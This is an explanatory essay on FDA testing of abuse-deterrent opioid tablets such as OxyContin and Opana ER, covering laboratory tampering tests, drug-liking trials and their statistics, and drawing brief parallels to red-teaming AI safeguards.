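# Abuse-deterrent opioid testing and its lessons for AI safeguards

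## Why opioid tablets were redesigned in 2010

Abuse-deterrent opioids are prescription painkillers designed to make getting high harder or the high weaker. The best known is OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone. Its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, changed the tablet in 2010 to make it harder to crush and dissolve. Endo Pharmaceuticals made a similar change to Opana ER, a brand of oxymorphone, and released the new version in early 2012.

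The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States and what they may claim about those drugs. It eventually let Purdue describe abuse-deterrent properties on OxyContin's label, but it never let Endo do so for Opana ER. In 2017 it asked Endo to stop selling the drug.

### How an extended-release tablet works

A patient in constant pain needs an ordinary oxycodone tablet every four to six hours. An extended-release tablet holds many hours' worth of the drug and releases it slowly after the patient swallows it whole. OxyContin, which the FDA approved in December 1995, was the first oxycodone product that patients could take every 12 hours.

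The slow release depends on the structure of the tablet. If someone crushes, chews or dissolves it, the drug meant for 12 hours comes out at once. The OxyContin label of October 2019, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, lists tablets from 10 mg to 80 mg and gives 10 mg every 12 hours as the starting dose for patients not used to opioids. A crushed 80 mg tablet therefore releases eight starting doses at once. FDA reserves the 60 mg and 80 mg tablets for patients who already tolerate opioids, and warns that crushing any OxyContin tablet can release a fatal dose.

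The speed at which a drug enters the blood matters as well as the quantity. *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), FDA's guidance to drug makers, cites research linking a fast rise of drug in the blood to a greater potential for abuse. FDA had relied on the same idea when it approved OxyContin twenty years earlier. It believed that slow absorption would prevent an immediate rush and so reduce abuse, and it pointed to MS Contin, a 12-hour morphine tablet sold since 1987 without significant reports of abuse. This reasoning was sound for an intact tablet but failed once the tablet was crushed. FDA knew that crushing and injecting a tablet could kill, and the original label warned of this. But according to FDA's timeline of its own actions, the agency did not foresee that crushing the drug to swallow or snort it would become widespread.

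According to that timeline, about 400,000 people admitted to using OxyContin for non-medical purposes in 1999, and 2.8 million did in 2003. These totals cover every kind of non-medical use, so they do not show how many people were crushing the tablets. Purdue had meanwhile been promoting the drug for its smooth release into the blood, which crushing destroys. *Reformulated Oxycontin Creating Public Health Problems* (Wolfe, 2020), testimony to FDA's advisers on behalf of the consumer group Public Citizen, quotes the Justice Department's 2007 statement on its prosecution of the company. According to that statement, Purdue's training used graphs that exaggerated how smoothly OxyContin entered the blood, and taught sales supervisors that this meant less euphoria and less potential for abuse.

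FDA tried other measures before it turned to tablet design. It strengthened the warnings in 2001, and for more than a decade it worked with manufacturers on programmes to manage the risks of opioids. FDA said these measures did not adequately control abuse, addiction or overdose. A redesigned tablet was attractive because it would work without any change in how doctors prescribed or how patients stored their pills.

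According to the FDA review that Wolfe quotes, the agency turned down Purdue's first application for two reasons. The supporting studies were poor, and Purdue planned to use the new formulation only for the lower strengths and keep selling the 60 mg and 80 mg tablets in the old one, under the same name. Doctors might then have assumed that the strongest tablets had the protection too.

### Routes of abuse

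A route of abuse is the way a person takes a drug for its high. FDA lists five for opioid tablets: people swallow them whole, crush and swallow them, crush and snort them, crush and smoke them, or dissolve and inject them. Crushing a tablet and swallowing the powder is enough to defeat the slow release. Snorting, smoking and injecting each need further preparation, which a designer can also make harder.

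Injection carries risks that other routes mostly do not. People who share equipment can pass on HIV and hepatitis C, the viruses behind the outbreak that FDA later associated with Opana ER. The tablet's inactive ingredients are also hazardous, because manufacturers choose them for swallowing rather than injection. For this reason, FDA tells researchers who want to study the injected drug in volunteers to prepare a proper injectable solution instead of using the tampered tablet.

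A partial barrier can therefore be worse than it looks. If people both snort and inject a product, and its maker prevents only the snorting, some of those who snorted may start to inject. FDA warned manufacturers about this in 2015. Switching from one route to another with the same drug is called a route shift, and a study that counts only snorting would record it as a success.

### What FDA means by "abuse-deterrent"

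FDA defines abuse as the intentional, non-therapeutic use of a drug, even once, to get a desirable psychological or physiological effect. It defines misuse as intentional therapeutic use in an inappropriate way. A patient who takes two tablets instead of one because the pain is bad is misusing the drug, while someone who takes the same two tablets for euphoria is abusing it. No formulation can separate these two cases, because the chemistry is identical.

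FDA's 2015 guidance defines abuse-deterrent properties as those "shown to meaningfully deter abuse, even if they do not fully prevent abuse". The word "shown" means that evidence is required, and FDA says this evidence can generally come only from comparing the product with another, called the comparator. The proper comparator changes as better products reach the market, so a tablet that compares well with a conventional one may look ordinary beside a newer rival. FDA declined to set a minimum size of effect for "meaningfully" and said it would weigh the totality of the evidence, from laboratory tampering tests to abuse after launch.

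The agency also avoids the older phrase "tamper-resistant" because its rules already use that term for packaging. The public may well think "abuse-deterrent" means more than FDA intends. *Abuse-Deterrent Opioid Analgesics*, an FDA page for general readers, explains that these drugs are not abuse-proof or addiction-proof, and that the aim is to make abuse "more difficult or less rewarding".

### The main designs

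Most of the products in this history rely on physical and chemical barriers. A physical barrier makes the tablet hard to break into small pieces. A chemical barrier makes the drug hard to extract, often by turning the material into a thick gel when it gets wet, so that it will not pass easily through a needle. The new OxyContin had both. FDA (2013) described the tablet as more difficult to crush, break or dissolve, and as forming a viscous gel. Endo built Opana ER on similar lines, using polyethylene oxide, an ingredient common to several products of this type. According to FDA's *Regulatory History of Opana ER* (2017), it was included to harden the tablet and to form a gel on contact with liquid. Although the two tablets had much the same design on paper, their later records diverged.

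Another design adds an opioid blocker, a drug that occupies the same receptors and cancels the euphoria. The manufacturer seals the blocker inside the product, where it stays inactive if the patient swallows the capsule whole. Crushing the product releases the blocker along with the opioid, so the product does not need to resist crushing. Embeda, which FDA approved in 2009, uses this design to combine morphine with the blocker naltrexone.

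A manufacturer can also add an unpleasant substance, such as one that irritates the nose when snorted. Or it can use a prodrug, which becomes the active opioid only after the body processes it, so grinding the tablet gains the user little. FDA's list also includes implants and long-acting injections, which are hard to tamper with, and combinations of these methods.

### The limit they share

Every one of these products must still deliver its opioid to the patient who swallows it as directed. FDA said in 2015 that, for this reason, there may always be some abuse. The products protect least against the simplest route, swallowing several intact tablets, because crush resistance, gels and sealed blockers only work when someone tampers with the tablet. An unpleasant additive could in principle deter people from swallowing large doses too, and FDA's guidance allows for that. But the agency concluded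 that the available technologies had not proved successful at deterring people from swallowing intact tablets or capsules, which it called the most common form of abuse.

Wolfe's testimony divides people who take opioids into three groups, which helps show who stands to gain from a barrier to tampering. The groups are patients who need opioids for pain, people who misuse or abuse them without regularly tampering, and people who regularly tamper in order to snort or inject them. He notes that a patient may also belong to one of the other groups.

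The redesign should change nothing for patients, and with OxyContin it largely did not. An FDA memo on the product noted that pharmacokinetic studies, which measure drug levels in the blood, found that the old and new tablets delivered comparable amounts of drug. The redesign does disadvantage the few patients who cannot swallow tablets and need a drug that someone can crush or dissolve for them, so FDA wants opioids without deterrent properties to remain available. It also does not protect people who swallow extra tablets, as FDA reviewers wrote in December 2009, before the agency approved the new OxyContin. Nearly all of the benefit therefore has to come from the redesign's effect on people who tamper with the tablets.

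A barrier can therefore work very well and still do little to reduce abuse overall. FDA's example is quick-acting tablets that combine an opioid with acetaminophen (paracetamol). People abuse these mainly by swallowing them, so making them impossible to snort might barely change the total amount of abuse. Wolfe complained that companies seeking approval steered advisory meetings towards pain patients and away from everyone else. FDA's stated position is broader. In draft guidance from June 2019, it said that for opioids it considers the risks of abuse, addiction and overdose "for both patients and others".

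### The sequence of events

- April 2010: FDA approves the reformulated OxyContin, with no claim about deterrence on the label.
- August 2010: Purdue stops shipping the original tablets and starts selling the new ones.
- December 2011: FDA approves the reformulated Opana ER, again without a deterrence claim. Endo replaces the original over the first few months of 2012.
- April 2013: FDA approves a label for OxyContin that describes its deterrent properties, and refuses to accept generic copies of the original.
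- April 2015: FDA publishes its final guidance on how to test and label abuse-deterrent opioids, two years after a draft.
- June 2017: FDA asks Endo to remove the reformulated Opana ER from the market. Endo agrees in July.

Purdue sold the new OxyContin for more than two and a half years before FDA accepted any deterrence claim for it, and FDA issued the final rules for judging such claims two years after that. When FDA approved the tablet in 2010, it knew that nobody had measured its effect on abuse, and it required Purdue to study whether the change reduced abuse, overdose, death and addiction in the community. Almost six years after the tablet went on sale, Janoff, Perrin and colleagues (2016), in *Protocol*, described one of these required studies, which Purdue paid for, and wrote that a comprehensive assessment of the tablet's effect on overdose was still lacking.

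Opana ER never had an abuse-deterrence label. Endo asked for one, but FDA refused because the data did not show that the new formulation could be expected to reduce abuse meaningfully. FDA approved the drug anyway because it met the ordinary standards for a painkiller. People often cite Opana ER as an abuse-deterrent product that failed, which is a fair description of Endo's intentions but not of the regulatory record, since FDA doubted the barrier from the start. FDA later asked Endo to withdraw the drug because market data showed a significant shift from snorting it to injecting it after the reformulation (FDA, 2017). Refusing the label had stopped Endo from advertising a benefit, but it had not kept the tablet away from people who would look for another way to use it.

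### From tablets to AI systems

Companies that build AI systems face a similar problem. They want their systems to help almost everyone who asks, but not the few who intend to do harm. In discussions of AI, "misuse" means this deliberate harmful use, which differs from FDA's sense of the word. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, filters, account monitoring or restricted access. A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets the system to give help its safeguards should block. Red teaming is an authorised attempt to defeat a safeguard in order to measure and improve it.

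FDA and the drug makers spent years working on how to test a barrier against people who want to defeat it, and how to find out when those people succeed and learn from it. AI developers now face the same problem, though a tablet and an AI system have little in common as objects and the comparison may fail in several places.

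## Laboratory attempts to defeat the tablets

Chemists working for the company that wants to sell a new abuse-deterrent tablet are usually the first to try to defeat it. FDA's 2015 guidance calls this work Category 1 testing. It is meant to show how easily someone could defeat the barrier, and the design of the human trials depends on the results. The guidance describes three other kinds of evidence. Category 2 studies measure drug levels in the blood, Category 3 studies ask volunteers how much they like the drug, and Category 4 studies track abuse after launch.

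### How the testing works

FDA tells companies to test the exact formulation they plan to sell. Testers begin with simple mechanical and chemical tampering and move on to more sophisticated methods until the barrier fails. They also test what patients might do without intending abuse, such as chewing a tablet.

Testers choose their measurements according to the route of abuse. For snorting, they measure the size of the particles they can produce. For injection, they measure how much opioid they can get into a liquid, how thick the liquid is and whether it will pass through a needle. If the product contains a sealed opioid blocker, they try to separate the blocker from the opioid. They repeat these tests on a comparator, because recovering 30% of the drug is a good result for the barrier if the older tablet yields 90% and a bad one if it yields 5%.

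They also have to record "the degree of effort required to bypass or defeat" the barrier, which is probably the most useful thing a laboratory can report. Every tablet has to release its opioid inside a patient, so a skilled chemist with enough time can presumably get the drug out of any of them. The products differ in how much skill, time and equipment this takes.

The method that releases the most drug is then used in the human trials, so any better method the laboratory missed is missing from the trials too. This matters most for injection, because volunteers receive a purpose-made solution rather than the tampered tablet, and researchers set its opioid dose from the laboratory's extraction results. If the laboratory extracts little opioid, the trial dose is small, and the tablet looks less attractive than it may be to someone with a better method.

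FDA said that laboratory data alone, without a human trial, could support a label statement about deterring injection. The National Center for Health Research (NCHR), a non-profit group in Washington, objected when a maker of oxycodone tablets sought such a statement. It wanted blood-level and abuse-potential studies first because it worried about unexpected effects of the formulation.

### When the testing can stop

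Once testers have defeated the barrier, FDA sees no need for them to try anything more sophisticated. For example, if a method extracts 90% of the opioid in ten minutes, they don't need to test the same method for thirty. This is sensible because people will use an easy method if it works, so finding a harder one adds little knowledge about deterrence. It also means that testers write down fewer recipes for defeating the tablets.

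FDA did not say how much of the drug testers must recover for a tablet to count as defeated. Recovering 90% plainly counts, but 40% is debatable. The rule also fits poorly with the instruction to use the most effective method in the human trials, because testers who stop at the first method that partly works may never find the most effective one. A company that considers 40% recovery a success for its barrier has no reason of its own to look for a method that recovers 80%.

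One successful attack proves that the barrier can fail, but even a hundred unsuccessful ones leave open whether a different attack would work. It therefore matters a great deal whether the testers tried what real users would try, which is presumably why FDA suggests asking people who abuse prescription opioids how they would go about it. A chemist knows the properties of the tablet's ingredients but is less likely to know how long someone will wait, what that person has at home, or how much of the drug they would accept losing. However, FDA says only that such interviews may be useful "in some cases", so a company can leave them out.

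Companies also had no standard set of attacks to run. In October 2016, six years after the new OxyContin went on sale, FDA was still working on standardised laboratory methods, according to the transcript of its public meeting *Pre-Market Evaluation of Abuse-Deterrent Properties of Opioid Drug Products* (2016).

### Opana ER in two laboratories

In March 2017 FDA showed its outside advisers what its own laboratories and Endo's had found when they tried to defeat the reformulated Opana ER tablet. The tablet resisted crushing and grinding better than most of the products Endo compared it with, and about as well as the reformulated OxyContin, although one tool still reduced it to fine particles.

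In the injection tests, testers tampered with 40 mg tablets, tried to get the opioid into a small amount of liquid, and drew the liquid through a needle. In some tests, they also pre-treated the tablet. The first four rows below come from a single set of conditions.

| Tablet | Laboratory | Pre-treatment | Share of the drug recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Opana ER | Endo | No | 0.4% |
| Reformulated Opana ER | Endo | No | 26–40% |
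| Reformulated OxyContin | Endo | No | 42–46% |
| Two generic oxymorphone tablets | Endo | No | 61–80% |
| Reformulated Opana ER | FDA | No | Up to 44% |
| Reformulated Opana ER | Endo | Yes | 50–67% |
| Reformulated Opana ER | FDA | Yes | Up to 79% |

The new Opana ER performs respectably compared with OxyContin but much worse than the tablet it replaced. In the only direct comparison of the two Opana ER tablets, testers recovered 26% of the drug from the new one and almost nothing from the original, which had turned into a thick, clotted gel. The original wasn't designed to deter abuse, but it resisted injection very well under those conditions. The redesign may therefore have made the tablet harder to snort but easier to inject, and a company that measured only crushing would have seen only the improvement.

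This was a single set of conditions, and other methods might have worked better on the original tablet, so FDA described the result cautiously. Endo had petitioned the agency to declare that it had withdrawn the original for safety reasons, which would have taken the generic copies off the market as well. FDA refused in May 2013. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Determines Original OPANA ER Not Discontinued for Safety Reasons* quotes the agency's reply, which said that "certain data suggest" the new tablet was easier to prepare for injection. HCPLive's *FDA Refuses to Remove Generic Opana from Market* (2013) noted that this contradicted what Endo had claimed. Yet the direct comparison came from Endo's own application, submitted in July 2010, almost a year and a half before FDA approved the new tablet.

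A percentage can also make a barrier sound stronger than it is, because a quarter of the drug in a tablet could still be enough for a high. Recovering 26% of a 40 mg tablet yields about 10 mg of oxymorphone. In one of Endo's trials, volunteers strongly liked a smaller amount when they snorted it as pure powder, and an FDA pharmacologist reasoned that an injection would need no more.

### Who chooses the attacks

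The table compares Endo's 40%, measured without pre-treatment, with FDA's 79%, measured with it. Without pre-treatment, the two laboratories recovered almost the same share of the drug, 40% and 44%, though they worked under different conditions. Endo also tried pre-treatment, and reported to FDA in August 2016 that it had recovered 67% of the drug in a liquid that its testers could not filter, and 50% in one that they could filter and draw through a needle. Later that month, FDA's laboratory reached 79% by combining a pre-treatment that Endo had already tried with a different tool and a different needle. The laboratory described the resulting samples as easy to filter and to draw into a syringe.

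The difference can be explained without supposing that Endo hid anything. Each laboratory tried only some of the many possible attacks, and the highest figure came from a combination that the other laboratory had not reported. A reader who saw only the tests without pre-treatment would have concluded that the barrier kept back more than half of the opioid, although it kept back about a fifth in the last row's test of the same tablet.

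The pre-treatment results that FDA presented all come from August 2016, more than four years after the tablet went on sale. Throughout that time, people who inject drugs could experiment with it without following a protocol, and they had no reason to stop at 40%. In 2015, FDA had warned in general terms that people may learn to defeat a technology over time, and that the label might then need to change.

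The best remedy seems to be a second laboratory that is free to choose its own methods. This can be quick, since FDA's two memos on its Opana ER tests are a month apart. But the second team needs to know exactly what the first one did, and neither the company nor FDA wants to publish that.

### How much to publish

A complete account of Category 1 testing would show readers how to abuse the product. FDA therefore lets labels describe these studies in general terms, "to avoid creating a road map" for defeating the barrier, but expects them to give the design and results of the human trials in detail. In FDA's model wording, a product resists crushing, breaking and dissolving "using a variety of tools and solvents". A doctor reading this cannot tell how wide the range of tools and solvents was, or how the product performed in the worst tests.

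FDA found a better compromise for the Opana ER meeting. It published the results but replaced the tools, solvents, temperatures, pre-treatments and needles with letters and numbers. Outsiders could see that Endo had compared the old and new tablets under only one set of conditions, and that pre-treatment made a large difference, without learning how to repeat any of it. But they could not tell whether the pre-treatment behind the 79% figure could be done in a kitchen or required a trained chemist. Category 1 testing is supposed to measure that effort, and FDA could restore most of the missing information by publishing a difficulty rating beside each code.

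Methods are also kept secret for commercial reasons, which have nothing to do with preventing abuse. The notice for the same meeting on Opana ER, FDA's *Joint Meeting of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2017), reserved the first 75 minutes for a closed session on the development of an extended-release opioid before it went on sale. The legal ground was the protection of trade secrets and confidential commercial information. FDA's *Advisory Committee Meeting* (2016) also lists a 90-minute closed session before the public discussion of a Pfizer capsule that combined oxycodone with an opioid blocker.

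The two reasons for secrecy deserve different treatment. The case for hiding a working recipe is strong because doing so protects the public, but the sensitive part is only which combination works on which product. FDA's own guidance openly lists the kinds of equipment and solvent that companies should try. Commercial confidentiality protects the company, and it can hide inadequate testing as easily as a valuable formula. Advisers can question the evidence in a closed session, but researchers outside the room have to trust that they asked about the right attacks. Red teams that test AI safeguards face a similar choice about what to publish.

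### The standard for generic copies

A generic drug has to match the original when a patient takes it as directed, but it can respond very differently to tampering. Under the same conditions, testers recovered 0.4% of the oxymorphone from the original Opana ER and between 61% and 80% from two generic tablets.

FDA's *General Principles for Evaluating the Abuse Deterrence of Generic Solid Oral Opioid Drug Products* (2017) says that if a brand-name opioid's label describes deterrent properties, a generic copy must be "no less abuse deterrent" by every potential route of abuse, including routes the label does not mention. FDA reasoned that people who abuse opioids might seek out a copy that was easier to tamper with, and that a copy that was weak on one route might move them to a more dangerous one. The copy can have a different design from the brand if it deters abuse at least as well.

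FDA set out the comparison for extraction in detail:

1. Testers group the attacks into tiers of rising difficulty and begin with the easiest.
2. They find the most effective way of physically tampering with each product separately, because the best attack on the brand may be a poor attack on the copy.
3. They measure how much opioid they can extract from the brand in a fixed time. If it is 50% or more with any solvent in the tier, FDA treats the brand as having no deterrence at that tier, and the comparison ends.
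4. Otherwise they compare the two. If R is the highest percentage extracted from the brand with a given solvent and T is the highest percentage from the copy, the company must show that T is less than R + 10.
5. If the copy passes with every solvent in the tier, testers move on to the next tier.

The company making the copy bears the burden of proof. The statistical test assumes that T is at least R + 10, and the company must reject that assumption at the 5% level for every solvent. FDA does not ask for a stricter level when there are many solvents. The copy has to pass every comparison, so adding solvents cannot make it more likely to pass by chance.

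The fixed margin of ten percentage points is proportionally loosest for the brands with the strongest barriers. If testers extract 25% of the drug from the brand, the copy must stay below 35%, so it can release almost two fifths more. If they extract only 2% from the brand, the copy can release almost six times as much and still pass.

Even so, this standard is firmer than the one for new products. It sets numerical thresholds for what counts as defeat and what counts as "worse", both of which FDA had declined to give in 2015. FDA also said that no reliable laboratory test existed for abuse by swallowing or snorting, and it recommended blood-level studies in people for those routes. When the guidance came out in November 2017, FDA had approved ten opioids with deterrent properties and no generic version of any of them.

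### What the laboratory leaves open

Well-run tests can measure how much effort it takes to defeat a tablet under the conditions tried, but not who will make that effort. Twenty minutes of work may deter a curious person but have little effect on someone in withdrawal, and the tests don't measure how many people are in each group. FDA acknowledged that it had limited data linking test results before approval to abuse after launch. It wanted every label that relied on such tests to warn that they may not fully predict what happens once the product is on sale.

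In its testimony on Opana ER, NCHR said that if a company has shown that a tablet is hard to crush, the label should call it "crush-resistant", and FDA should reserve "abuse-deterrent" for drugs that significantly reduce the chances of abuse. It added that many doctors take "abuse-deterrent" to mean less addictive. The proposed label would have suited the reformulated Opana ER well, since the tablet resisted crushing in Endo's tests but did much less well on extraction.

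Laboratory tests also don't show what people will do when one method stops working. Predicting that requires comparing the results for different routes, as the FDA pharmacologist did at the March 2017 meeting. The body absorbs only about 10% of swallowed oxymorphone, volunteers in a trial had found the new tablet less rewarding to snort, and the extraction tests had shown that people could prepare it for injection. He said these findings together might predict that some users would switch to injecting. FDA already had reports of serious illness among people who were injecting the tablet.

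## Trials of blood levels and drug liking in volunteers

In EN3288-114, a trial Endo submitted to FDA, volunteers found the new Opana ER less rewarding to snort. Like many such trials, the trial measured both blood levels (Category 2) and drug liking (Category 3).

### Blood levels

In a Category 2 study, researchers give volunteers the tampered product, the intact product and a comparator, take blood samples over the following hours, and plot the opioid's concentration against time. The curve shows the peak concentration and the time to peak, and the area under it measures total exposure. FDA also wants the area under the early part of the curve, such as the first 30 minutes or two hours, because two products can deliver the same total at very different speeds.

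FDA asks companies to assess how fast blood levels of the drug rise because this rate is linked to abuse potential. The usual explanation is that people feel a sudden effect more strongly and connect it more easily with taking the drug. The evidence FDA cites includes one experiment that varied how fast cocaine and the opioid hydromorphone were injected, and another on the sedative diazepam. These experiments support the general idea, but they don't show how much more slowly a crushed tablet has to raise blood levels before people lose interest in it.

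Webster, Pantaleon and colleagues (2018), in *Intranasal Pharmacokinetics of Morphine ARER, a Novel Abuse-Deterrent Formulation*, compared a tamper-resistant morphine tablet with an ordinary extended-release one. Volunteers snorted crushed tablets of each kind. With the tamper-resistant tablet, the peak morphine concentration was 49% lower and exposure in the first half hour was 75% lower, so the peak alone understates the difference. The "abuse quotient", which is the peak concentration divided by the time to peak, was 77% lower.

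Webster and colleagues, several of whom worked for the tablet's developer, then checked whether blood levels matched how much people liked the drug. Their curves had an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 means that a curve passes through every point. But they fitted the curves to the averages of only three active treatments, and a curve with two adjustable numbers will usually pass close to three points that lie in order. The result is therefore little evidence of whether blood levels predict how much an individual will like the drug.

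The FDA lets healthy volunteers join studies of swallowed opioids if they also take naltrexone, which blocks the high but leaves the opioid's blood levels measurable. For studies of snorting, it wants only people who have snorted opioids before. If tampering doesn't change blood levels when people swallow or snort the product, a trial of drug liking by those routes may be unnecessary.

### How a drug-liking trial works

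A Category 3 trial usually recruits recreational opioid users who have experience taking opioids by the route under study but are not physically dependent. Each volunteer takes every treatment in random order, days apart. This crossover design lets researchers compare the same person's responses to different products. The trial is double-blind, so neither the volunteers nor the trial staff are supposed to know which treatment each volunteer is taking. One treatment is a placebo and another is a positive control, an opioid known to produce strong liking.

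Before the main trial, researchers give volunteers naloxone, an opioid blocker that brings on withdrawal in anyone who is dependent, and exclude those who react. The remaining volunteers take the control opioid and the placebo in a qualifying phase. Only those who can tolerate the opioid and tell it apart from the placebo continue. In the morphine trial, 27 of the 48 people who reached this phase passed it.

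Selecting volunteers this way makes the trial more sensitive, because someone who cannot tell an opioid from an inert powder is unlikely to notice a deterrent. But some noise remains. FDA noted that about 10% of volunteers who qualify still give the placebo a liking score above 65 later in the trial, and 5% score it above 75.

Blinding is difficult because experienced users can often see or feel the difference between a fine powder and coarse granules. Researchers use opaque containers and add inert material so that the volumes match. They can also give two preparations on each occasion, one to snort and one to swallow, with at most one active. But the bulk and coarseness of a crushed tablet may help put people off, so disguising them completely could remove some of the deterrent effect. FDA therefore accepts that companies may need to keep those differences.

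The main measure is drug liking. At set times after the dose, volunteers rate how much they like the drug "at this moment" from 0 (strong disliking) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (strong liking), and researchers use each person's highest score. Later, volunteers say how much they liked the drug overall and whether they would take it again.

How much volunteers like a drug can differ from how willing they are to take it again. FDA (2018), in a briefing for its advisers, described an oral trial of Arymo ER, an extended-release morphine tablet. Volunteers liked it less than the comparator, but their willingness to take it again did not fall by a statistically significant amount. FDA declined to conclude that the tablet could be expected to deter abuse by mouth. That seems right, because someone who likes a drug slightly less but would happily take it again has not been deterred.

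### FDA's test for a meaningful difference

Call the mean peak liking C for the positive control, T for the tampered test product and P for the placebo. FDA's 2015 guidance sets two requirements:

- **The trial must work:** C − P must exceed a margin of at least 15 points.
- **The product must deter:** C − T must exceed d × (C − 50), where d is a fraction between 0 and 1 that the company fixes in advance.

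A score of 50 is neutral, so C − 50 is how far the volunteers' liking for the control exceeds neutral. Liking for the tampered product has to be lower than C by more than the share d of that excess. A fixed number of points would be a worse standard, because a ten-point drop removes two thirds of the excess when the control scores 65 but less than a quarter when it scores 95.

FDA did not say what d should be. A smaller d makes the test easier to pass, but the company has to set d in the trial protocol and cannot change it after seeing the results. Both requirements are statistical tests at the 2.5% level, so the measured gap has to exceed the margin by enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

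FDA also asks for an analysis of individuals. If one volunteer's peak liking is c for the control and t for the tampered product, the percent reduction is:

(c − t) / (c − 50) × 100%

A volunteer who scores the control at 90 and the tampered product at 70 has a 50% reduction. FDA considered replacing the 50 in the formula with the volunteer's own placebo score but rejected the idea. If this volunteer had scored the placebo at 70, that formula would have given a 100% reduction, even though they still liked the tampered product. Anyone who scores the control at 50 or below counts as having no reduction.

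A "responder" is a volunteer whose reduction is at least d. The company tests, again at the 2.5% level, whether more than half of the volunteers are responders, so a bare majority is not enough. In a trial with 38 people, at least 26 would have to respond. The company may instead test whether the median reduction is greater than d. FDA treats both tests as secondary to the comparison of means.

### The Opana ER trial

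In study EN3288-114, volunteers snorted 7.5 mg of oxymorphone, either from a tampered Opana ER tablet or as pure drug powder. They also snorted an inert powder and a tampered tablet with no drug in it. FDA presented the results to its advisers in March 2017. The liking scores come from the 38 people who completed the trial.

| Measure | Tampered Opana ER | Pure drug powder | Inert powder |
|---|---|---|---|
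| Mean peak concentration in blood (ng/mL) | 2.84 | 6.03 | – |
| Median time to peak concentration (hours) | 1.5 | 0.25 | – |
| Mean peak drug liking | 70.32 | 87.82 | 50.29 |
| Mean peak overall liking | 60.66 | 81.79 | 53.34 |
| Mean peak willingness to take it again | 59.79 | 81.66 | 53.82 |

The control scored 37.5 points above placebo, well over the 15 that FDA asks for. Tampered Opana ER scored 17.5 points below the control, which is 46% of the control's 37.82-point excess over neutral. If d is 0.3, a value used only for illustration, the margin is 0.3 × 37.82, or 11.3 points, and the 17.5-point gap exceeds it by about 6 points.

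These are point estimates, and the formal test also depends on the uncertainty of the difference. That uncertainty depends on how closely volunteers' scores for the powder and the tablet were correlated, which can't be calculated from the averages and standard deviations in FDA's presentation. If the scores were uncorrelated, the tablet would beat the margin by about 2.1 standard errors and only just pass, since the test requires slightly more than 2. If volunteers who scored the powder high also tended to score the tablet high, it would pass more comfortably. FDA reported that the fall in liking was highly significant (p < 0.0001), but it is much easier to show that liking fell at all than that it fell by more than 30%.

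The trial used one dose, which Endo had chosen with a pilot study of pure powder. Mean peak liking in the pilot was 63.3 at 2.5 mg, 76.2 at 5 mg and 96.3 at 7.5 mg. The tampered tablet scored 70.32, between the two lower doses, so the barrier reduced liking about as much as cutting the dose of powder by a third to two thirds. The comparison is rough because only six people took each dose in the pilot and the main trial used a separate sample. Opana ER came in tablets of up to 40 mg, more than five times the amount tested. The trial did not show whether people who snorted more of the drug would have liked it as much as the powder, or whether the bulk of the crushed tablet would have stopped them from snorting more.

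Endo also tested its new tablet against pure powder and left out the original Opana ER. FDA's guidance allows this, and FDA's pharmacologist predicted from the study that people would snort the new tablet less than the original. To do so, he had to assume that snorting the original was about as rewarding as snorting the powder.

### The OxyContin trial

Purdue's trial of the reformulated OxyContin included both comparisons. It ran from January to April 2010, before the new tablet went on sale. Harris, Perrino and colleagues published the full results in *Abuse Potential, Pharmacokinetics, Pharmacodynamics, and Safety of Intranasally Administered Crushed Oxycodone HCl*. Purdue paid for the study and employed several of the authors.

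Thirty recreational users with a history of snorting drugs entered the treatment phase, and 27 completed it. They snorted a placebo and 30 mg doses of oxycodone in four forms: pure powder, the original tablet crushed, the new tablet crushed finely, and the new tablet crushed coarsely. The liking figures below also appear on the label that the FDA approved in April 2013.

| Measure | New OxyContin, finely crushed | Original OxyContin, finely crushed | Pure drug powder |
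|---|---|---|---|
| Mean peak concentration in blood (ng/mL) | 29.4 | 59.6 | 52.1 |
| Median time to peak concentration (hours) | 2.08 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Mean peak drug liking | 80.4 | 94.0 | 89.3 |
| Median peak drug liking | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean peak willingness to take it again | 64.0 | 89.6 | 86.6 |

The new tablet halved the peak level of oxycodone in the blood and roughly doubled the time to reach it. Total exposure was about the same for all the active treatments, so the volunteers eventually absorbed most of the oxycodone, and the redesign mainly slowed absorption. Some of the drug was lost because granules fell from the nostrils of ten volunteers who snorted the finely crushed new tablet, compared with two who snorted the original.

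The new tablet had a much smaller effect on liking than on blood levels. Mean peak liking was 13.6 points lower than with the original tablet, or 31% of the excess over neutral, and 8.9 points lower than with the powder, or 23%. With d at 0.3, the margins would be 13.2 and 11.8 points. The new tablet would exceed the margin against the original by only 0.4 of a point, which is less than the uncertainty in a trial of 27 people, and would miss the margin against the powder. The result would therefore depend heavily on the choice of control, and Endo's trial used only the powder.

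The other measures were more favourable to the new tablet. Harris and colleagues asked volunteers to choose between another dose and various sums of money, but gave them neither. On average, the volunteers valued the new tablet at about $17 and the original at about $28. Their willingness to take the new tablet again was 14 points above neutral, compared with about 40 for the original.

You can't tell from an average how many people a product failed to deter. A 30% average reduction in liking could mean that everyone liked the drug 30% less, or that it lost all its appeal for three people in ten and none for the rest. The OxyContin results were closer to the second case. Twelve of the 27 volunteers had no reduction in liking for the crushed new tablet compared with the powder, while nine had a reduction of at least 30%, including six with at least 50%. Half of the volunteers scored the crushed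 new tablet at 88 or higher.

Under the responder test in FDA's 2015 guidance, at least 20 of the 27 volunteers would have had to respond. Only 15 had any reduction in liking, so the new OxyContin would have failed however small a reduction counted as a response. This does not make the approval a mistake, because Purdue ran the trial five years before FDA published that guidance, and FDA judged the trial together with the laboratory evidence. But the 12 volunteers who had no reduction, nearly half of the sample, are presumably the most likely to keep snorting the crushed tablet.

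### From the trial to the street

The volunteers differ from the people regulators worry about most. In the morphine trial, their average age was 25, and they had used opioids recreationally about once a week or less over the previous 12 weeks. The OxyContin trial excluded anyone who reported drug dependence in the past two years. There are good ethical reasons for this, because giving opioids to people who are trying to quit could cause a relapse. But a dependent person may take a drug mainly to stop withdrawal, and enjoyment scores are a poor measure of how well it does that. Such a person may still want a dose that acts slowly and gives little pleasure.

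*Designing Opioids That Deter Abuse*, a review article, notes that researchers often generalise from healthy drug users even though it is unclear how well the results predict behaviour in other groups. It also warns that people who abuse opioids may not tell investigators the truth. In one study, nearly a quarter of respondents said they had used a fentanyl patch that was not yet available. Researchers who test whether AI systems help people cause harm also have to rely on stand-ins for the people they worry about.

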